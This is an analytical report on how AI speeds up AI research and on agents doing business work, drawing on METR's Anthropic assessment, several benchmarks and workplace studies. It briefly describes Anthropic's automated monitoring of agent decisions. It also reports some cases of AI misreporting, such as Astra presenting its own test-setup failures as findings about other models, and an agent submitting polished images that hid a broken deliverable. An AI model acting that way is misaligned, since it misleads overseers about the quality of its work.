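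Anthropic is therefore using its own product to grade that product, and the sample includes only work that left a record. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project, the decision may never enter the sample. The scale also has a sharp boundary between 3 and 4, which a category can cross when staff start approving a finished whole instead of joining the pieces together themselves. That may be a modest change, so the increase from under 1 to 26 percent doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. The ratings also don't measure how important a category is. Deciding which model to train next might take a few people an afternoon and affect everybody else's work for months.

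AI appears to do least in decisions of that kind. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's phases, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, while most of the growth was in more practical work such as coding, technical help and monitoring. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. A decision to cancel a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if people consulted agents about every important choice. But OpenAI states that people still make these choices, including whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

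At Anthropic, the people who supervise Claude can't look at most of what it does. In August, an automatic monitor checked over a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so most serious. IT之家 reports these figures as measures of safety oversight, and they don't show how carefully researchers read the results they approve. But they suggest that "supervises" in Epoch AI's scale can't mean following an agent's work step by step.

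### Activity and progress

Anthropic reported earlier in the year that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. (Merging code means adding it to the company's shared programs.) Eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. If $h$ is the share of the original working time that goes to things AI can't speed up, and AI makes the rest $k$ times as fast, then the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

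$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}.$$

If a researcher spends half her time coding and her coding becomes eight times as fast, her work overall becomes only $1/(0.5 + 0.5/8) \approx 1.8$ times as fast. Even if coding took no time, her work would be twice as fast.

Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's figure that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. If every project needed code and other work in the same proportions as before, a researcher who spends half her time coding could finish at most twice as many projects, so she would merge at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means something else has changed. She may be using code in place of other work, for instance by testing four versions of an idea instead of thinking about which is best. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with his conclusion,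 which depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before. The extra code may also be worth less. A comment on Kwa's note describes developers who test more product ideas at lower cost but find good ones about as often as before.

In a survey about AI use published in May, METR (2026) tried to deal with this problem by asking separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes, and value is how much more the person's work is worth to the team or its leaders. A researcher who uses an agent to make twelve charts in the time one used to take is twelve times faster at making charts, but if the team needed only one, the other eleven add almost no value. Value can also rise more than speed if AI helps people do more valuable tasks, which a comparison of times would miss.

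Surveys also have weaknesses. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report from February, thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and poorly framed, and earlier METR research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected in April that another such survey mostly captured impressions and didn't correspond to any particular kind of speed-up. It raised the possibility that Anthropic expected overall progress to double only once the survey figure reached 40. If so, the reported fourfold gain would be compatible with very little acceleration.

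The number of experiments is a better measure of progress than lines of code, but OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power as the number of experiments per person rose. Computing power is also an unreliable measure. In August, after finding signs that a model called Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, OpenAI allocated 59.2 percent fewer chips to certain training work on Astra-class models. Researchers used the free chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. The total therefore changed little, even though work on one of the company's most important models had slowed sharply.

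The same objection applies to agents' running time. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time an agent spends repeating a mistake also counts toward the total.

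### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best way to avoid these problems is to measure the models that this activity produces. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

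The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score of Anthropic's best models rose in two periods:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025}}.$$

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the rate has probably about doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

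Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The recent internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

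METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but considers the share very uncertain. At 80 percent, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in speed, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Such evidence would be difficult to get because Anthropic can't repeat the same year without Claude and compare the results.

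METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks contain. A model that improves twice as fast at repairing programs with a known fault may not improve twice as fast at deciding which program is worth writing. The acceleration METR found is therefore in an ability that fixed-target experiments had already shown to be strong, and it provides little evidence about open-ended research.

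Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that the removed material includes the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion about whether human judgement is slowing Anthropic down.

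METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

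AI companies have reasons to report both high and low figures, so not every figure is necessarily an exaggeration. High figures can impress investors and customers. Evidence of rapid acceleration also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for AI companies to slow down together. Low figures, however, make it easier to argue that a model has not reached a level that would require stricter precautions. Anthropic says it plans to let several independent organisations place evaluators inside the company with access to its data, which would help most if they could publish what they find about bottlenecks.

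### Acceleration without better judgement

Research at Anthropic is apparently speeding up, yet the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed at open questions. People may be supplying the judgement that those agents lacked. At a company, a researcher can spend a few minutes telling an agent to start again, which may save days of the agent's work. The interventions at OpenAI and the approval required for a rating of 4 both fit this explanation.

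A doubling of speed leaves plenty of room for it. Suppose people keep all the work that needs judgement, which takes up 40 percent of the original time, and agents make the other 60 percent six times as fast. The speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{0.4 + 0.6/6} = 2,$$

so research could go twice as fast without agents taking over any of the judgement. This treats labour as the only limit, whereas research also has to wait for computing power. It does suggest a test, however. With people still doing 40 percent of the original work, even infinitely fast agents could not raise the speed-up above 2.5. If staff and working hours stayed the same and research kept accelerating well past that point, either agents would have taken over some of the judgement or research would have needed less of it than 40 percent. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers'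 effort and to become the main bottlenecks.

Much of the progress may not need this kind of judgement. Many steps in building a model can be scored, such as making training faster, repairing a dataset or raising a benchmark result. An agent with enough computing power can test a hundred variations without being good at predicting which will work, as the agents in fixed-target experiments did. A companion essay to Kirgis and colleagues' study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, calls weakness at open questions an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI must overcome it before it can improve itself without people. The essay also warns that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are removed. For example, developers did not realise how much good practice environments would matter until models began to benefit from reasoning for longer.

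The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports both explanations, since AI systems found many small improvements but people contributed the Muon optimiser. A company could advance quickly for a year on small improvements and still depend on people for the next idea like Muon. Benchmark scores don't show this dependence, because one deep idea and fifty small adjustments can raise them by the same amount.

The companies may also have better agents than those in published experiments, because their staff can use unreleased models and far more computing power. Outside readers could tell these explanations apart only if the companies published records they already keep in some form: what people said when they intervened, who proposed the ideas used in a finished model, and how often researchers rejected an agent's choice of what to try next.

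## Business work: task tests and workplace experiments

An agent that speeds up AI research might still be poor at preparing a tax return or designing an advertisement. Several groups have tested agents on business work by giving them assignments that professionals had already completed and comparing the results. The agent always has to find a method and carry it out, but how much it has to frame the problem itself depends on who wrote the assignment.

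### Work with a full brief

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *GDPval* from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. Other experts chose between a model's product and a professional's without knowing which was which. The best models of 2025 were approaching the professionals' quality.

The newest scores come from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-written data. Grok 4.6 scores 86.0 percent on the original tasks, which are public, and 61.8 percent on Mercor's extended version. Claude Opus 5 drops from 85.6 to 62.9 percent. Claude Fable 5 leads the extended version with 65.3 percent, although its 78.6 percent on the original tasks is the lowest of the top five. Some developers have probably tuned their models to the public tasks, since harder tasks alone should leave the order roughly the same.

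*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects are worth a combined $144,000, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. In 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Fable 5.

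In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with the emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise cut, plus pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. She supplies a photograph and a table of measurements. She has already decided what the ring should look like, so the jeweller or agent only has to make it. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs still looked unprofessional.

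The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four older systems matched the human one, then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.25 percent. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of work agents are bad at. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a company choose between two agents, but a person would still need to decide whether the work was good enough to use.

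The assignments in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) leave even less to frame. Sun, Han and colleagues asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each expert had to supply a description, the input files, the software to use, the expected product and a way of marking it. Reviewers sent back anything incomplete, and engineers tried out the tasks before the experts approved them. Programs do most of the marking. The guidelines reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could mark it objectively, but accept the task of reproducing an existing game with a named program. A game designer would probably consider designing the game the more important part of the job.

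The best agent in the original study, running GPT-5.5, passed 24 percent of the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent on a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and averaged 63.2 percent with partial credit.

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that agents mainly lack knowledge of the field. If so, even a full brief leaves out much that a professional knows. But part of their evidence is that agents write improvised scripts where an expert would use specialised software, and an agent might do that because it has trouble using a mouse and menus. The choice of model also made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold, so better models may prevent many of these failures without anybody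 writing down the missing knowledge.

### A new employee's context

Companies rarely prepare assignments this carefully. Epoch AI ran a test closer to ordinary employment by giving agents tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get, but only one attempt and no help.

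In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to its staff. Yet Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. On another task, Fable produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's house style. A designer works out from such examples that the organisation likes to make one point per chart, even if nobody has said so.

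In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two models and four others also failed to meet the standard. These results slightly understate progress, because Epoch AI drops tasks that AI has mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

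### Requests that leave things out

Some tests also make the agent discover part of the process. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench as having 600 public business workflows across 47 simulated applications. Its designers added company policy rules and misleading records, and a program checks whether the agent left everything in the right state. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in July, at 18.1 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

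*Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses 516 support tasks, from car insurance to hotel bookings, in which the agent must ask a simulated customer or employee for private information. The agent must also record its decision in the company's usual form. If it makes the right decision but enters a nonstandard value in one field, it fails. Knowing the standard values is a small piece of process knowledge, and a new employee would probably get one wrong once and then be corrected.

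Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. *DAYJOB: Tax* concentrates on problems the client has not noticed. In one assignment, an industrial services company believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews shows them working in five states, where it may owe tax. In another, a client named Anna has moved out of her condo and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date qualifies her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, because she will have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale is delayed past August 2027, she may lose the break.

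GPT-6 Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it every time. Nobody had told Opus to look for a deadline, so an AI system can sometimes detect that a client's question is too narrow. But Opus also told a separating couple, without verifying it, that they were not legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

The best pass rate was 10.8 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Surge AI sells training data, so it has some reason to publish a test that models fail. It also counts an attempt as a pass only if the work meets at least 95 percent of the criteria. Suppose an assignment has 30 criteria and an agent has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one independently. It must meet at least 29, and the chance of that is

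$$0.9^{30} + 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.18.$$

An agent that gets 90% of things right would therefore fail more than 80% of the time. A client might well want a tax return held to a standard that strict.

| Test | What the agent receives | How its work is judged | Newest leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, original tasks | Expert-written assignment and files | Originally, experts choosing blind | Grok 4.6, 86.0% |
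| GDPval, Mercor's extension | Further tasks of the same type | Mercor's scoring | Fable 5, 65.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full specification, including the software | Mostly programs | Opus 5.5, 38.2% |
| Remote Labor Index | Client's brief and files | People, against a professional's work | Fable 5, 15.8% |
| Epoch AI's own work | A new employee's context | Epoch AI's criteria for staff | 65% of criteria met, no work acceptable |
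| AutomationBench | Workflows with misleading records and policy rules | Programs | GPT-5.6 Sol, 18.1% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Incomplete requests and conflicting records | At least 95% of experts' criteria | Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% |

Agents tend to score lower when they have to work out more for themselves, but the table is poor evidence that this causes the lower scores. Agents score lower on the Remote Labor Index than on AutomationBench even though the Remote Labor Index gives them a proper brief, probably because making a good video is hard whatever the instructions. The tests also use different models and standards.

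Patwardhan and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found that models did better on GDPval when the assignment contained more context. This agrees with what *SkillsBench* found about written procedures. Neither result shows how much worse an agent would do if it had to find the context in old emails. Nobody has yet published the experiment that would measure this, in which the same agents do the same office job once with the full brief and once with only the records and some colleagues to ask.

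### Learning from the best support staff

Workplace experiments test AI on the job, usually with a person still in charge. *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, is the most informative one on tacit knowledge. It studied about 5,000 customer-support staff who worked by chat for a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare staff who had it with staff who didn't yet. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies, which staff could ignore.

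The assistant's developers had trained it on the company's past support conversations. They labeled each conversation with whether it had solved the customer's problem, how long it had taken and whether the person answering was one of the best performers. The assistant learned from these examples what good support staff tend to write, so the best performers never had to explain what they did, which many of them probably couldn't have done.

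Staff with the assistant solved about 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced and least skilled improved by around a third, while the best gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with six months' experience who didn't. Their messages also came to resemble those of the best performers. When the assistant was down, staff who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions.

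This is good evidence that a machine can pick up tacit knowledge from records and pass it on. A knowledge engineer of the 1980s would have interviewed the best performers and learned only what they could put into words. But the machine's knowledge still came from the best performers. If the company releases a product with a new fault, there are no past conversations about it, and somebody has to help the first few customers without the machine's suggestions. People had also decided what counted as success, which was fairly easy because a customer usually knows within minutes whether the software works.

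The assistant used a version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Later models know far more before they see any of a company's records, so less of their knowledge has to come from those records. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs without it. Researchers without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. A general-purpose model therefore supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have brought, without having learned it from that colleague.

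*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports an experiment that gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4-based adviser on their phones. On average the adviser made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse, apparently because they asked about harder problems. AI therefore widened the gap between strong and weak performers, which it had narrowed in the support centre. The business owners had to decide what to ask and whether the advice suited their business, while support workers were given suggested answers to questions customers had already asked.

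### What the foundry's records would contain

The manufacturer from the invoice example could train a system on its clerk's past payments, much as the software company trained its assistant on old chats. The records would show that she pays the foundry early, but they would include the reason only if the purchasing manager had confirmed the agreement by email.

The records don't show the effect of paying late, because the company has never done it. The support assistant could compare conversations that went well with ones that went badly, but here every payment was early and every casting arrived, so nothing in the data shows that one depends on the other. A system looking for savings could reasonably conclude that the clerk has a bad habit of paying for castings before they are made. It might guess that the castings depend on early payment from other evidence, such as a foundry's refusal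 to quote for the part.

The old email could also be out of date. The foundry may have plenty of cash by now, or another firm may have learned to cast the part, and the clerk might not have this information either. To find out, the clerk or the system would have to call the foundry or ask for new quotes. If the foundry is still financially weak, the finance director has to decide whether the company should keep lending it money.

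Her feeling that an invoice looks forged is a better candidate for learning from examples, if the company has kept the forgeries she caught. The company would have no labelled examples of the forged invoices she missed and paid.

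## What firms report, and what happens to staff knowledge

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 American businesses every two weeks, and 24.6 percent reported using AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The reported share of businesses using AI depends a good deal on how the question is worded. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recounts that until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The bureau then broadened the question to "any of its business functions". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the share at 10 percent in September 2025, under the old wording, and 17.3 percent two months later, under the new wording. A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements could have answered no in September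 and yes in November without changing anything. The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence".

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) uses 2025 surveys of about 6,000 firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues) uses a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey. Over a third of them work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, and large firms use AI more. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) puts the share of all businesses that pay for AI at more than half, but its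 figure appears to cover only businesses whose payments Ramp, a financial software company, can see. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms whether they use any of several AI technologies.

| Source | Who | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| ONS | UK businesses with 10 or more staff | Use of at least one AI technology | 35% |
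| Ramp | US businesses in its payment data | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Firms in 12 euro area countries | Any use | About 70% |
| McKinsey | Staff and managers in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Most of this use is light. Only 10 percent of the UK businesses that use AI told the ONS they use it extensively, or about 3.5 percent of all UK businesses with ten or more staff. In the euro area, 7 percent of firms call their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

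### Why few firms report a profit

In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents say AI has had some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. Only 6 percent credit AI with at least 5 percent of that profit and also call its effect significant. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and an employee may not know how much of a year's profit came from AI. Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect. Nine in ten executives in their study reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Yet 80 percent of McKinsey's respondents think AI has made them personally more productive.

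Missing process knowledge could explain the gap. A firm that doesn't know how its clerks work cannot easily automate their work, so it gives them a chatbot, and the few minutes they save don't show up in its accounts. But most firms haven't yet tried to automate a whole job. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's survey. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, most commonly writing or editing. About 2 percent had cut jobs because of it. The response rate was only around 10 percent, but the survey covers business conditions in general, so firms' views on AI probably didn't determine whether they answered.

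Surveys of obstacles to using AI give only indirect evidence about process knowledge. In June 2026, 41 percent of UK businesses with ten or more staff told the ONS that nothing had held them back. Lack of expertise was among the most common obstacles, named by about 18 percent of businesses with 100 to 249 staff. Between 7 and 14 percent of businesses, depending on size, named cost, and fewer named regulation or employees' concerns. An earlier ONS analysis also found that many firms had trouble identifying a use for AI. Technopolis Group, which helped to survey 3,500 British businesses for the government in 2025, reports that the main barriers were no identified need and limited AI skills.

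The expertise these firms lack is mostly in AI. *Drivers of AI adoption and investment intentions* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized Irish firms, also found that knowledge-related barriers help explain which firms use AI, but it measured how well they understood the technology and its benefits. Not knowing how the firm's own work gets done isn't among the leading answers in these surveys. Difficulty in finding a use for AI comes closest, since a manager who has never seen the clerk at work would hardly know which part of her job to automate. But such a manager might not report the problem. The chief executive in Huising's study realised how little he understood his company only after seeing a map of it.

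Other explanations have at least as much support. One in five McKinsey respondents says running costs, such as model fees, have limited their organisation's use of AI. Agents still do realistic office work poorly enough that many firms would have to check everything they produce. Some firms also lack good records. For *Minds and machines*, Pedota interviewed people at eight firms built around AI and concluded that the data a firm has accumulated shapes what it can later learn with AI. A model's knowledge can also go out of date when the market changes.

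Reorganisation is also slow. MIT Sloan quotes the economist Kristina McElheran as saying that very few people "start with a blank slate" when they plan their work, and compares the delay to what happened with the steam engine. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's most successful group had fundamentally redesigned how they work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. That group had only 92 people, and a firm already making money from AI has more reason to redesign its work, so redesign may be partly a result of success.

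None of these surveys compares firms that mapped a process before trying to automate it with firms that tried to automate the same process by giving the system only their records and a goal. Such a comparison would be more informative.

### What three companies learned from automating

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), by Elmira van den Broek, Anastasia Sergeeva and Marleen Huysman, comes close to directly testing whether automation needs human understanding. The researchers spent two years observing the development of a machine-learning system to help a large international company choose job candidates. The developers wanted to keep the company's recruitment experts out of the process so that the system would use data to learn who was likely to do well, without picking up the recruiters' prejudices.

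They did not manage it. The developers and recruiters ended up combining the system's predictions with the recruiters' expertise. Working with the system also changed the recruiters by making them think about how they judged candidates. As with R1 in the 1980s, people expressed some of the knowledge that went into the system only after they had seen an early version. This is one company using older technology, but it supports the view that a firm may need its experts without having to map what they know in advance.

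In *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, published in Communications of the ACM, system administrator Tom Limoncelli describes a project in which the experts did the automating themselves. His team looked after hundreds of physical computers that ran thousands of virtual machines, simulated computers that customers rent. Whenever a physical computer failed, someone had to move its virtual machines elsewhere, try simple fixes such as switching it off and on, order a repair and return it to service.

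The team divided this process into five tasks and wrote a tool for each. People used the tools by hand for some time before the team wrote a program to decide which tool to run and when. The program followed the same method as the staff. It left a machine alone if someone was working on it, and alerted staff when it couldn't classify a situation. Calls to the person on duty fell from once or twice a day to usually less than once a week. People still handled tasks with vague requirements, such as deciding whether a new computer model was good enough to use.

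Limoncelli's team knew the work thoroughly but had misjudged the goal of one task. The hardest remaining task was an elaborate procedure that avoided restarting a customer's virtual machine but risked losing data. Once the routine work was gone, the team had time to ask why it was doing this, and realised that customers would much rather have a restart than lose data. It switched to a simpler procedure that it had already automated.

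Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed part of its automation. In February 2024, it reported that an assistant using OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The average customer got an answer in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring staff again so that customers could always speak to a person.

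It isn't clear from Siemiatkowski's remarks whether the assistant lacked knowledge that experienced staff had or whether customers wanted to talk to a person. In either case, the company had relied too heavily on what was cheap and fast, and took more than a year to say so publicly.

### Reading a process from its logs

Process mining is meant to show how work happens without asking the people who do it. It usually starts from the records of a company's central systems, rather than from one worker's clicks as Robidium does. Each entry needs a case number (for example, an invoice number), an activity and a time. Software puts the entries for each case in order and combines thousands of cases into a single map of the process.

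One of the first methods, the alpha algorithm, which Wil van der Aalst and colleagues published in 2004, uses only the order of events. Write $a > b$ if activity $b$ comes directly after activity $a$ in at least one case. The algorithm then reasons as follows:

- If $a > b$ but never $b > a$, then $a$ leads to $b$.
- If both $a > b$ and $b > a$, the two can happen in either order.
- If neither occurs, there is no direct link between them.

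For example, out of 1,000 invoices the manufacturer receives, the clerk matches 992 to the delivery record before paying. The other eight are from the foundry, and she pays those first and matches them when the rest of the castings arrive. Because the log contains both sequences, the alpha algorithm produces a process map that allows either step to come first for any supplier. An automatic system built from this map might pay for goods that never arrive.

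Newer methods count how often each sequence occurs and let the analyst hide rare ones. With a threshold of 1 percent, the foundry's eight invoices disappear and the map shows the rule in the manual. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by making a separate map for each supplier, but only if she has reason to suspect that suppliers matter. Software can also search for features that the unusual cases share, and would probably find the foundry quickly.

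Phone calls to the purchasing manager and conversations at somebody's desk leave no entry in the log. If two people share a login, the log merges their work. It also doesn't show whether an invoice that sat untouched for three days was waiting for a decision or for the clerk to come back from holiday. Process mining can still correct a manager's false picture of a process, and may do so better than an interview. It is much weaker at explaining why people do what they do, which a company needs to know before it removes a step.

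### Employees who keep what they know to themselves

Companies that ask their staff for the reasons may not get them. Forrester's *The AI Automation Fallacy* claims that frontline employees know how the work is done but hoard that knowledge because they fear AI will replace them. Forrester, a consultancy, offers no data for this.

The idea is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the engineer Frederick Taylor complained that workers deliberately worked slowly with the aim of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done". The workers had good reason, since employers who found out often cut the rate paid for each piece. Taylor was a consultant too, with methods to sell, but he knew the practice firsthand from working in a machine shop.

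In an experiment reported in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Lee, 2026), knowledge workers wrote down some of their professional expertise and then decided whether to let others reuse it. They were less willing to allow reuse by AI than by people. Those deciding about people tended to mention helping others, while those deciding about AI worried about losing control and being replaced. Workers who did share gave AI much the same kind of material as they gave people, so the reluctance mainly affected whether they shared at all. Workers also wanted a say in the reuse and credit for it, which suggests that a company could overcome some of the resistance by offering both.

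This supports part of Forrester's claim, but it doesn't show how much employees withhold from their own employer, who can ask repeatedly and may already own what they have written. Employees in general also don't seem to expect AI to cut jobs. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 percent. Employees may be more afraid if their company has announced that it will automate their jobs.

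Withholding knowledge also matters less when it is already in the records. The support staff whose old chats trained an AI assistant did not have to explain anything, so they had little chance to hold anything back. The clerk could withhold the reason for her early payments, because that reason may not be in any record.

### Supervisors who no longer do the work

Even if a company gets everything it needs from its staff and the automation works, it may then lose the knowledge it would need to supervise the system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factories and power stations in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and Friedrichsen applies it to AI agents in *AI and the ironies of automation*.

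Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch the process and take over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may act like a beginner in an emergency. She may also miss the emergency, because even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a screen on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Automation gives the operator what Bainbridge called "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant were relying on skills they had learned in years of manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills.

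Limoncelli describes a related problem, the "leftover principle". If a company automates the easy parts of a job and leaves the rest to people, their work becomes harder on average, and they lose the easy tasks that kept their skills fresh. A reader wrote to him about a system that had become impossible to debug because nobody remembered the manual process it had replaced. Limoncelli thinks his own team avoided this because its members kept improving the tools and so kept learning how the repairs worked.

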